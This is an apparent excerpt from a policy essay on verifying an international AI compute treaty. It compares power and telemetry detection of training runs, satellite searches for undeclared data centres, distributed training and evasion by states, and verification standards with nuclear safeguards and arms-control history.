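*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. These were taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop processor to data-centre chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses 930 five-second recordings from a current sensor clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The recordings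 cover 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the electricity use of a whole data centre.

| Study | Main result | Results for the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43–87% detected |
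| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and non-AI work apart | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulation) | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged | Covered by the same figure, for five kinds of disguise |

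These are good results for a young field, but none of the studies shows that a treaty inspectorate could rely on the method. Rahman and Tajdari's readings come through software that the chip's owner controls, so their accuracy holds only if new hardware protections stop the owner from forging them. A clamped sensor avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and a large site might need one for every chip.

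A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. It can detect training because chips that train together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. But in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the main training run used 90% of the computing power. A run on 390 chips out of 100,000 would produce a far fainter signal. Other equipment with a similar cycle also sets off the detector.

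Disguising a banned training run slows it down, which helps inspectors even when they fail to detect it. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. Based on small training experiments, the most effective disguise in the simulation would need 93% to 267% more compute. If that holds for larger models, a banned run that takes 30 days on 390 chips would take 58 to 110 days when disguised this way.

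False alarms are a bigger obstacle at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training but also flagged 3.06% of other work. If 390 of the 100,000 chips at a site were training in secret and the rest were running permitted inference, one round of checks would flag about 386 of the chips that were training and 3,050 that were not, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. Repeating the checks would help if the errors were random, but a permitted program that resembles training would set off the alarm every time.

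Kimpson instead used a detector that needed no examples of training. It learned only the patterns of electrical current during declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and flagged anything else. In a test that hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, it caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. The model was also tiny by commercial standards, with 168 million parameters.

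The method depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. If the operator ran training while inspectors were recording, the detector could later miss hidden training. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, repeat them on different days, and regularly test the detector with training they had started themselves. A data centre with many customers would have to declare far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test the method in that setting.

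An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson likens it to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent cause. Even with a perfect training detector, inspectors would still have to investigate, because the draft allows approved training up to 10^24 FLOP. From minute to minute, a legal run looks the same as the early part of an illegal one. Inspectors would have to add up the computation over the whole run and know which model it belonged to.

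### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training and inference that these detectors rely on. Generating a model's attempts at a task is ordinary inference, and a developer can do it on separate chips that never update a parameter.

A rough calculation shows how much of a training run could look like inference. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains on every token once, generation uses a quarter of the operations. But chips generate text inefficiently. If they reach 5% of their top speed when generating and 40% when training, generation takes up 73% of the chip time. Inspectors who classified every chip correctly would find almost three-quarters of them doing inference. The share would be higher still if the developer discarded most of the generated text instead of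 training on it.

Some chips must still perform the updates, and inspectors could find those. To count the whole run against the treaty's limit, they would also have to show that the training used text from the other chips, which would require records of network traffic or an honest declaration. The experiments mostly covered training in which the same chips process the data and update the parameters, so their detection rates may not apply here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation as the two converge.

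Some inference might be dangerous, such as a capable model doing research on building a better one. Scher and colleagues consider such use much harder to verify than training. A power meter could show that a model was running, but inspectors would also need to know what it was working on.

### Limiting the chips instead of watching them

The inspectorate would in effect create the missing physical line between uses if it slowed chips or the links between them. It could also limit the chips' memory bandwidth, or limit the precision of their arithmetic to separate AI from other work. Most AI training and inference uses 16 or fewer bits per number, while many scientific simulations need 64.

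Slowing the links between servers is the most developed of these ideas. Chips that train a model together have to share their parameter updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A training run needs many thousands of updates. The answer to a user's question is only a few kilobytes, so slower links between servers would barely affect inference, provided that the links inside each server stayed fast enough to run large models.

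But the low-communication training methods that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite would reduce the 27 minutes to about 16 seconds. Inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit until it interfered with permitted work too. Reinforcement learning makes this even harder, because chips that only generate attempts send back text and need new parameters only occasionally.

Mechanisms inside the chip could give inspectors the most detailed view. Baker and colleagues think these mechanisms could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but expect severe security problems, since neither side would trust the other's suppliers, and insecure chips might need replacing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand capable governments that fear getting caught. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports a much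 wider range of expert opinion, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It notes that engineers could add tamper-detecting power and network meters to existing chips, but that these cannot confirm anything about the computation itself.

Until such mechanisms mature, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at the sites. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. Unlike a meat inspector, who can see a diseased carcass, an inspector at these sites could not see a training run by looking at a server. The inspectors' main job would therefore be to guard the instruments, check that nobody had changed the cables, and collect samples of the servers' work to be rerun. The IAEA also uses technology to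 support its staff, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world.

If inspectors remain unsure how chips are being used, the draft's remedy is to switch the chips off. Counting them then works as it does for plutonium, because a chip without power cannot train anything and inspectors on site could notice if someone reconnected it. Shutdowns would therefore make the draft easiest to enforce, but they would also do the most economic damage. Much would depend on how much doubt the inspectorate tolerated before ordering a shutdown, and the article requires only "sufficient assurance".

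### Does the IAEA not check use as well?

Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that the IAEA has never relied on counting alone. Operators can misuse reactors and centrifuges, like chips, without moving them, and the agency has ways to detect this.

A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. A 25-megawatt research reactor could therefore make about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, in a year. Inspectors can monitor the reactor's power to check how much plutonium it could have produced, and check the core and spent fuel for undeclared uranium. Similar reasoning connects the number of chips, their speed and their running time to a total FLOP.

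At enrichment plants, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust. In January 2023, during an unannounced visit to Iran's plant at Fordow, they found that the operator had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the agency later said that it had no further questions about the particles for the time being. Counting the centrifuges would not have revealed the changed connections or the higher enrichment.

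The reply is right that misuse in place is an old problem, and several of the IAEA's procedures would suit data centres. Operators could declare their plans in advance, inspectors could arrive without notice, and instruments could stay on the equipment between visits. But the checks at Fordow worked partly because enrichment releases particles that stay on walls and pipes for a long time. Material accounting also supports these checks, because a cheater must hide both the uranium used for secret enrichment and the enriched product.

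A secret training run takes in data and electricity and produces a file. A model with 100 billion parameters would fit on a memory stick, and its owner could copy it without leaving a gap in any inventory. Evidence of what a chip did exists only if somebody recorded it at the time. When a camera fails in a plutonium store, the IAEA can measure the plutonium again. But if the instruments monitoring 100,000 H100s failed for three hours, inspectors could count every chip the next morning and still not know whether a banned run had taken place.

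## Finding undeclared data centres and training runs without a blast signal

Inspectors know where declared data centres are, but a government that wanted to break a compute treaty could train its model in an undeclared one, and the other parties would have to find that building from outside.

For all but the smallest explosions, the equivalent search under a test ban is fairly easy. A nuclear test is over in less than a second, stations on other continents record it within minutes, and few civilian activities resemble it. A training run lasts for days or weeks, in a building that may look like its neighbours. Take a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, which needs about 390 H100s for 30 days. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, it uses:

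**390 kW × 720 hours ≈ 281,000 kWh**

In a month, a data centre can release as much energy as about 240 tonnes of TNT, half the yield that the CTBTO says it can detect anywhere in the world. A bomb releases that energy in about a millionth of a second and shakes the rock around it, while the data centre releases it gradually as warm air, as nearby offices and cold stores also do.

### What a data centre gives off

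A data centre needs electricity, cooling, equipment and staff, and each leaves some trace. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant shows roughly how much power a building can use, and the power shows roughly how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. Epoch's analysts follow a site from land clearing to finished roof, and they search building permits and other documents for its address.

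Satellite images, permits and company statements can give quite precise estimates. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* uses them to put one American site at 16 megawatts (MW) and 20,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images from orbit also reveal when a site starts work, but the company sells such images, and its customers already know where their sites are.

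Finding a data centre is harder than studying one that is already known. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. Epoch AI warned in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together have a lot of computing power. As far as anyone knows, the owners of those sites were not even trying to hide them.

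Suppliers and employees can also reveal an undeclared data centre, since suppliers know who bought chips, transformers and chillers, and employees know where they work. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this evidence is scarcer for smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention. They expect little from intercepted communications, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the network inside the building. Sensors can pick up the vibration and noise of fans and compressors, even from underground, but only from close by, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion and nearly useless for a search.

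### The pulse of synchronised training

The power use of a large training run rises and falls as its chips switch in step between calculating and communicating, which gives it an outward signal that most industry lacks. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues measured these swings on production systems at Microsoft (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). Power can drop as often as once a second or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the job, and a single data centre's use can swing by tens of megawatts. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

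*EasyRider*, a 2026 paper by Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford, estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. The change takes milliseconds, but a fast gas turbine can adjust its output by only 10 to 20 MW per minute.

This pulse in power demand could help identify training, much as the ratio of two kinds of seismic wave helps identify an explosion. Ordinary industrial loads do not produce such fast, synchronised swings, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). Inference may produce smaller swings because fewer servers work in step, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains.

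The grid can also carry an oscillation a long way. In January 2019 the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 MW, setting off an oscillation across the eastern North American grid that stopped only when operators took the plant offline. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. Many of the sensors needed to detect such oscillations already exist, because grid operators use phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current many times a second. According to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026), the technical standard guarantees their accuracy up to 2 or 5 cycles per second, depending on the type. That covers most of the range Choukse and colleagues measured. Detecting faster swings requires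 recorders that capture the full electrical waveform and produce far more data, so *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a US Department of Energy article, recommends using them alongside phasor measurement units.

Electrical oscillations would be less useful for monitoring an AI treaty than seismic waves are for monitoring a test ban, because seismic waves cross borders freely while the oscillations stay largely within one connected grid, where the host country's utilities own the sensors. Small runs would also be hard to detect. On the Stanford figures, each chip adds a swing of about 560 watts, so a run on 390 chips would swing by about 0.2 MW, less than an electric train draws when it pulls out of a station.

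The pulse also endangers the grid, so it may disappear for reasons unrelated to any treaty. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert about computing loads at its most serious level. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that the alert followed significant oscillations and cases in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load vanished within seconds. NERC (2026) found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. Several North American grid operators have proposed limits on the oscillations a large customer may cause.

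Engineers have several ways to meet such limits:

- **Dummy work.** Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe software at a 150 MW Meta site that gives the chips meaningless calculations whenever they would otherwise idle. They report that it removed the training pulses completely and slowed the real work by less than 3%.
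- **Chip settings.** Nvidia has built power smoothing into its newer chips, including a minimum power level and limits on how fast power use can change.
- **Batteries in the racks.** Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that spreads each drop over tens of seconds, with no change to the training software.
- **Batteries for the whole site.** One common type can offset only 40% to 60% of the swings, depending on the grid, according to earlier work cited in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

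Smoothing can remove the pulse in a data centre's power use, and it has already done so at one very large site. It adds an overhead of a few per cent and makes the site easier for the grid to supply, whereas muffling a nuclear test requires a huge cavity and may not work. Since honest operators will also smooth their power use, inspectors can't infer anything from a missing pulse. Average power use remains as a signal, and dummy work slightly increases it.

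### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how large a facility has to be before others can identify it by its buildings and power use. Their figures, shown in the table, assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335–1,325 |
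| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some company-owned and Chinese sites. Koopmanschap and Barten derived the middle range from the other two.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW because a data centre of that power fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling plant of a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A 1 MW data centre has no cooling towers, and a 0.1 MW one fits into a 12-metre container and uses the kind of air conditioning found in 43% of American commercial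 buildings.

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images, and its results fit this account. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites is a small sample, and a classifier that recognised half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. But the physical explanation makes the result believable.

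Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads at 10 MW. The US government has identified 137 such mines. A 0.1 MW data centre is one of millions of commercial customers, including supermarkets with large refrigerators.

The amount of computing power that fits under the 10 MW threshold also grows every year. Ardestani and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of an H100, so a 10 MW building full of the newer chips could hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The building would look the same in satellite images as one full of H100s, but a training run inside it would go twice as fast.

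The danger of satellites missing small clusters depends on the training limit. Under the 10^27 FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path*, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to finish a banned run, so satellites could miss anything smaller without much danger. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a cluster drawing about 0.4 MW, too small to expect satellites to find, could violate the limit within a month.

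### When the owner is hiding

A government could also actively hide a data centre, for instance by generating its own electricity, which would keep the site out of the utility's records, or by choosing a building with an obvious other purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other countries could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 could exceed even the 10^27 FLOP limit within four months.

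Little evidence supports these numbers, as their source acknowledges. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis using open sources. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not rule out detecting smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. The estimated effect of concealment is even less certain, so it would be a mistake to write either number into a treaty.

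Tracking every new chip from the factory would help the search, because a hidden site could then use only chips made before tracking began, and these age. The search would mostly be a task for the treaty's first years, though anything missed early on could still do damage.

### The undeclared plant as the closer parallel

Test-ban monitors can wait for a blast signal, but IAEA inspectors have for decades had to consider whether a state has built a plant it never reported. Such a plant can be as hard to detect as an undeclared data centre. A small centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year fits in a large hall and needs on the order of 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 H100s.

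Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss a secret weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and in November 1990 inspectors found all of its declared uranium in place. Elsewhere, it was spending heavily on secret enrichment, mainly with large electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes. Some of the weapons work took place at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

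National intelligence had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme too. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. According to the US Air Force's later survey of the war, inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Coalition aircraft bombed the main enrichment plant at Tarmiya without knowing its purpose, although the enrichment process used a great deal of electricity.

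Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. They also had American satellite images and information from a defector. In June 1991 they photographed a convoy of trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month. An AI treaty is unlikely to begin with such powers, because Iraq accepted them only after losing a war.

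North Korea's case went better at first. The IAEA exposed the false declaration of 1992 with cloth wipes from the equipment at Yongbyon. One clue was a natural clock. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium-241, but its plutonium-241 decays into americium at a steady rate. For the first few years:

**americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 0.05 × years since separation**

A sample with a ratio of 0.05 is about a year old, and one with a ratio of 0.15 is about three years old. The dust at Yongbyon gave several ages, although North Korea had declared a single operation. The plutonium in North Korea's waste also did not match the plutonium it had shown to inspectors.

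American satellite images then pointed to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the missing operations. In February 1993 the United States showed the images to the IAEA's board, which backed a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The IAEA had found the discrepancy through its own analysis, but it never got into either site and could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

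Later discoveries relied even more on outsiders. An Iranian exile group publicly named the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Israeli intelligence identified a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. American, British and French leaders revealed the plant at Fordow in 2009, days after Iran hurriedly told the IAEA about it. Baker counts such cases as failures of the older inspection system, but notes that each weapons programme ended or came to light before it produced a bomb. A similar system for AI could do worse, because a secret training run may take weeks, whereas these plants took years to build.

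### From the Additional Protocol to challenge inspections

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, related research, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places and take samples, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for other buildings at a site they are already visiting. They can also ask to see undeclared locations. The host may cover sensitive equipment if inspectors can still answer their question another way.

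More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not signed it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Most proposals for AI treaties include similar measures. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six provide for challenge inspections, six for satellite surveillance and five for protecting whistleblowers. The table compares the nuclear methods with the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose Article X covers challenge inspections.

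| Need | Nuclear practice | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from governments | States choose what intelligence to give the IAEA | Intelligence agencies help to locate chips, and the United States and China also check independently |
| Tips from insiders | Defectors and exiles, with no special protection under the NPT | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers |
| Access to undeclared places | Usually 24 hours' notice under the Additional Protocol | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year per country |
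| Wider declarations | Mines, research and centrifuge workshops | Chip factories and restricted research |
| Traces of past activity | Particles on walls and equipment | None, so inspectors look for the chips |

The missing traces matter less at an undeclared site than at a declared one. Inspectors who find 400 H100s in an unregistered warehouse do not need to know what the chips have computed, because the draft forbids an unregistered cluster of that size whatever its use. Like material accounting in North Korea, the chip register lets inspectors check whether a declaration is true, which is easier than establishing what the declaring party has done. The owner can still move the chips before inspectors arrive, so the draft lets officials search departing vehicles.

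Twenty inspections a year are far too few for a blind search. If a country has 10,000 buildings that might hold a small cluster, 20 random visits have a 0.2% chance of including the one that does. Inspectors therefore depend on good tips, as they did in 1991 and 1993.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need little or no access from those that require the suspected state's approval. A country can use the first group to choose a target for the second. The weak point is using evidence from the first group to get access for the second. To win approval for a special inspection in 1993, the United States had to reveal some of what its satellites could see. Under the draft, American officials with evidence against China would have to convince an Executive Council on which China has a veto.

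Intelligence can also be wrong or invented. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq later that month, and their own investigators afterwards found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A treaty that allows force against secret data centres needs a way to check intelligence about them on the ground before anyone acts.

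Whistleblowers may be the best source of information on small sites, since a person can recognise a cluster that satellites cannot pick out, but they are also the least predictable. Whistleblower protections do little for someone who cannot leave the country, and a government can choose staff for their loyalty.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might avoid having a conspicuous building by splitting training across distant sites. Low-communication training methods make this possible, and they also weaken limits on the links between chips. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 398*, saw work at Google DeepMind as further reducing the need for single vast data centres.

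Large companies already split training between sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. But those sites were large and had fast connections, so splitting the work did little to hide it.

Runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, announced what they called the largest run of this kind, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the two runs used:

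**Prime Intellect: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP**

**Covenant-72B: 6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP**

The larger run is about a thousandth the size of the largest training runs of 2025, but almost half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It was eight times larger than the run less than 18 months earlier, and bigger ones may have followed since March. Open projects like these publicise their work, so they prove that the method works but provide little evidence of whether anyone could use it secretly.

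MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a hidden training network would not stay secret. The parties would have collected most chips at the start, leaving few for such a network. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of small sites, and no one could guarantee that they would all keep quiet. Members of the Executive Council could also carry out random inspections, though under the draft they would need each other's consent.

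The argument about technicians is strong for a network of that size. Suppose each site has one chance in a thousand of being exposed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n sites is exposed is:

**1 − 0.999^n**

This is almost 100% for 10,000 sites and about 2.5% for 25 sites. But 25 clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that can stay undeclared, are enough to complete a banned run in about 30 days if the chips lose no time to communication. Real losses would lengthen the run or require a few more sites. MIRI's reply therefore holds for an attempt to match the largest models, but is much weaker for a run just over the draft's limit.

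The simple test for inspectors also fails at small sites. A visit to any one of the 25 would reveal nothing illegal, so inspectors would have to show that the sites were working together.

Working together does produce one signal that a single building does not. The chips must exchange updates over outside networks. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the developer updates it after every 10 million tokens. A run of 10^24 FLOP then covers about 1.7 trillion tokens and needs about 167,000 updates. Even at a hundredth of the usual traffic, or about 2 gigabytes per update, each site would send:

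**167,000 × 2 GB ≈ 330 terabytes in a month**

This much data is several hundred times what a typical household uses, and it would keep a one-gigabit connection busy almost all the time. Developers could reduce it by sending updates less often or compressing them more, though this might make the model worse. An internet provider could notice a small office sending data at this rate day and night, but some legitimate businesses do the same. Foreign inspectors would need the provider's records, and a government running the network in secret would have a strong reason to withhold them.

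## How sure and how quick detection has to be

A compute treaty could still work despite a few hidden clusters if the models trained on them were too weak to matter. Arms control officials have long accepted that they will miss some breaches, but they want to be confident of catching any breach large enough to matter, early enough to respond.

### The test that Nitze gave the Senate

This standard, "effective verification", comes from the American debate over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Paul Nitze, who had headed the American delegation when the talks began, defined it at the Senate's hearings. It meant that if the Soviet Union broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively" and deny the Soviets the benefit. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) takes the wording from a 1992 Senate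 report. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, had proposed much the same test in 1979, calling it "adequate" verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the American standard in similar terms.

Nitze explained his reasoning in a speech a week after the signing. The speech is included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of preventing that, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed.

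Events soon tested his argument. In early 1990 East Germany announced it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned. The United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. Together they had 72, equal to about 4% of the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union had by then declared and was destroying. American negotiators had not asked about missiles held by Soviet allies, partly because West Germany had a similar arrangement with the United States. The US government found that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith but still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

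Governments and experts often disagree about which violations are significant. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists it among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister calls it a clear breach but not a militarily significant one, because the radar could do little to help shoot down American missiles.

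Small breaches can also add up. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker extended Nitze's test to cover "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass had concluded that verification deters large secret violations but not minor stretching of limits to see how the other side reacts. A developer who split one banned training run into 99 legal ones would be stretching limits in this way.

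The standard is hardest to meet when the permitted number is zero. Ford (2009) pointed out in *FMCT Verification*, a paper on the proposed fissile material treaty, that the strategic balance would not collapse if China, with 200 to 300 warheads, secretly made material for 30 more. But one or two bombs' worth would matter a great deal in a country that had none.

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP also sets the permitted number of such training runs at zero, but the first violation would not necessarily be significant, because 50 to 100 existing models already exceed that limit. Its significance would depend on the gap between the legal limit and the level at which models become dangerous. If models became dangerous only at 10^26 FLOP, the 390 H100s that can reach the legal limit in 30 days would need more than eight years to reach the dangerous level with the same methods. Negotiators can't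 calculate the gap because nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

### How likely detection has to be

A cheater who expects to gain more will accept a higher risk of getting caught. Let G be the gain from a breach that the other parties miss, L the loss from one that they catch in time, and p the chance that they catch it. A government that simply weighs the average outcome will cheat if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or:

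**p < G ÷ (G + L)**

If a state would lose as much from being caught cheating as it would gain from cheating undetected, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The chance has to be 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and 99% if the gain is 99 times the loss. In this calculation, a breach discovered too late counts as undetected.

Governments may estimate G very differently for advanced AI. Daley, in War on the Rocks, notes that a large enough lead might be decisive and lasting, in which case the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues consider the gain illusory, because they expect a race to superintelligence to destroy the winner too. A government that agreed with them would need little deterrence, but one that expected to control the technology might cheat even if it had a 90% chance of getting caught. Monitoring therefore has to be good enough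 to deter the party least worried about superintelligence.

The loss depends on how other governments respond after they detect a breach. Edward Ifft, in Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls this response probably the weakest part of verification regimes. The Soviet Union did not admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation until 1989, six years after its discovery. After inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium, the IAEA's board took about 15 months to refer the country to the Security Council.

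Governments also have to agree that a breach took place. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton test limit, according to Hafemeister, who worked on the issue at the State Department. The agencies had the same seismic data but disagreed about how to correct it for the rock beneath the test site. President Reagan resolved the split by charging a "likely" violation, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990. Officials could disagree in the same way about an alarm from a power meter at a data centre, and they might have only days to decide.

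### What a late discovery leaves to be done

The George W. Bush administration had its own version of Nitze's test. According to the Arms Control Association, Paula DeSutter, the administration's senior verification official, said the United States had to detect a breach early enough to have it reversed, or else to reduce the threat and deny the violator the benefit. The table applies this test to a breach discovered late under each kind of limit.

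| Breach found late | What the violator already has | What it still needs | Whether others can reverse the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium removed from a store | Bomb material, possibly already shaped | A complete weapon and a way to deliver it | Yes, if they recover the material |
| Secret nuclear test | Data on how the design performed | Warheads, and missiles or aircraft | Not the knowledge, but they can still restrict material |
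| Banned training run | A finished model | Chips to run it | Only if they find every copy |

Material accounting aims to give warning before missing material is made into a bomb, though the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium is longer than a prepared state would need to make the bomb's parts. Even after the material has been made into a bomb, it is still a physical object that inspectors can measure if the state gives it back. South Africa built six nuclear warheads, dismantled them around 1990 and let the IAEA check its past production of enriched uranium.

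A country that secretly tests a device is usually further from its goal. India exploded its first device in 1974 and, by most accounts, had no weapons that its aircraft could deliver until around 1990. But the delay depends on what else is ready. The United States tested its plutonium design on 16 July 1945 and dropped a bomb of that type on Nagasaki 24 days later, because it had already made the plutonium. Discovering a test late is therefore easier to tolerate when other controls limit the violator's material.

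Much less can be done once a training run has finished. A ten-gigabit connection could send a model with 100 billion parameters to another country in under three minutes. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of a recent essay on the nuclear analogy, contrasts bomb materials, which inspectors can track, with models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. A state that promised to delete a banned model could not prove that it had destroyed every copy.

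The violator still needs chips to run the model, which may give other governments some time. If they fear that a rival will use the model to speed up weapons research, they can try to cut off the rival's computing power before it has used the model widely. But if they fear that the model will escape human control, as Scher and colleagues do, they have to detect the violation before training ends.

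### The time a response takes

For a breach that nobody can reverse, the parties have to meet this condition:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to finish the run**

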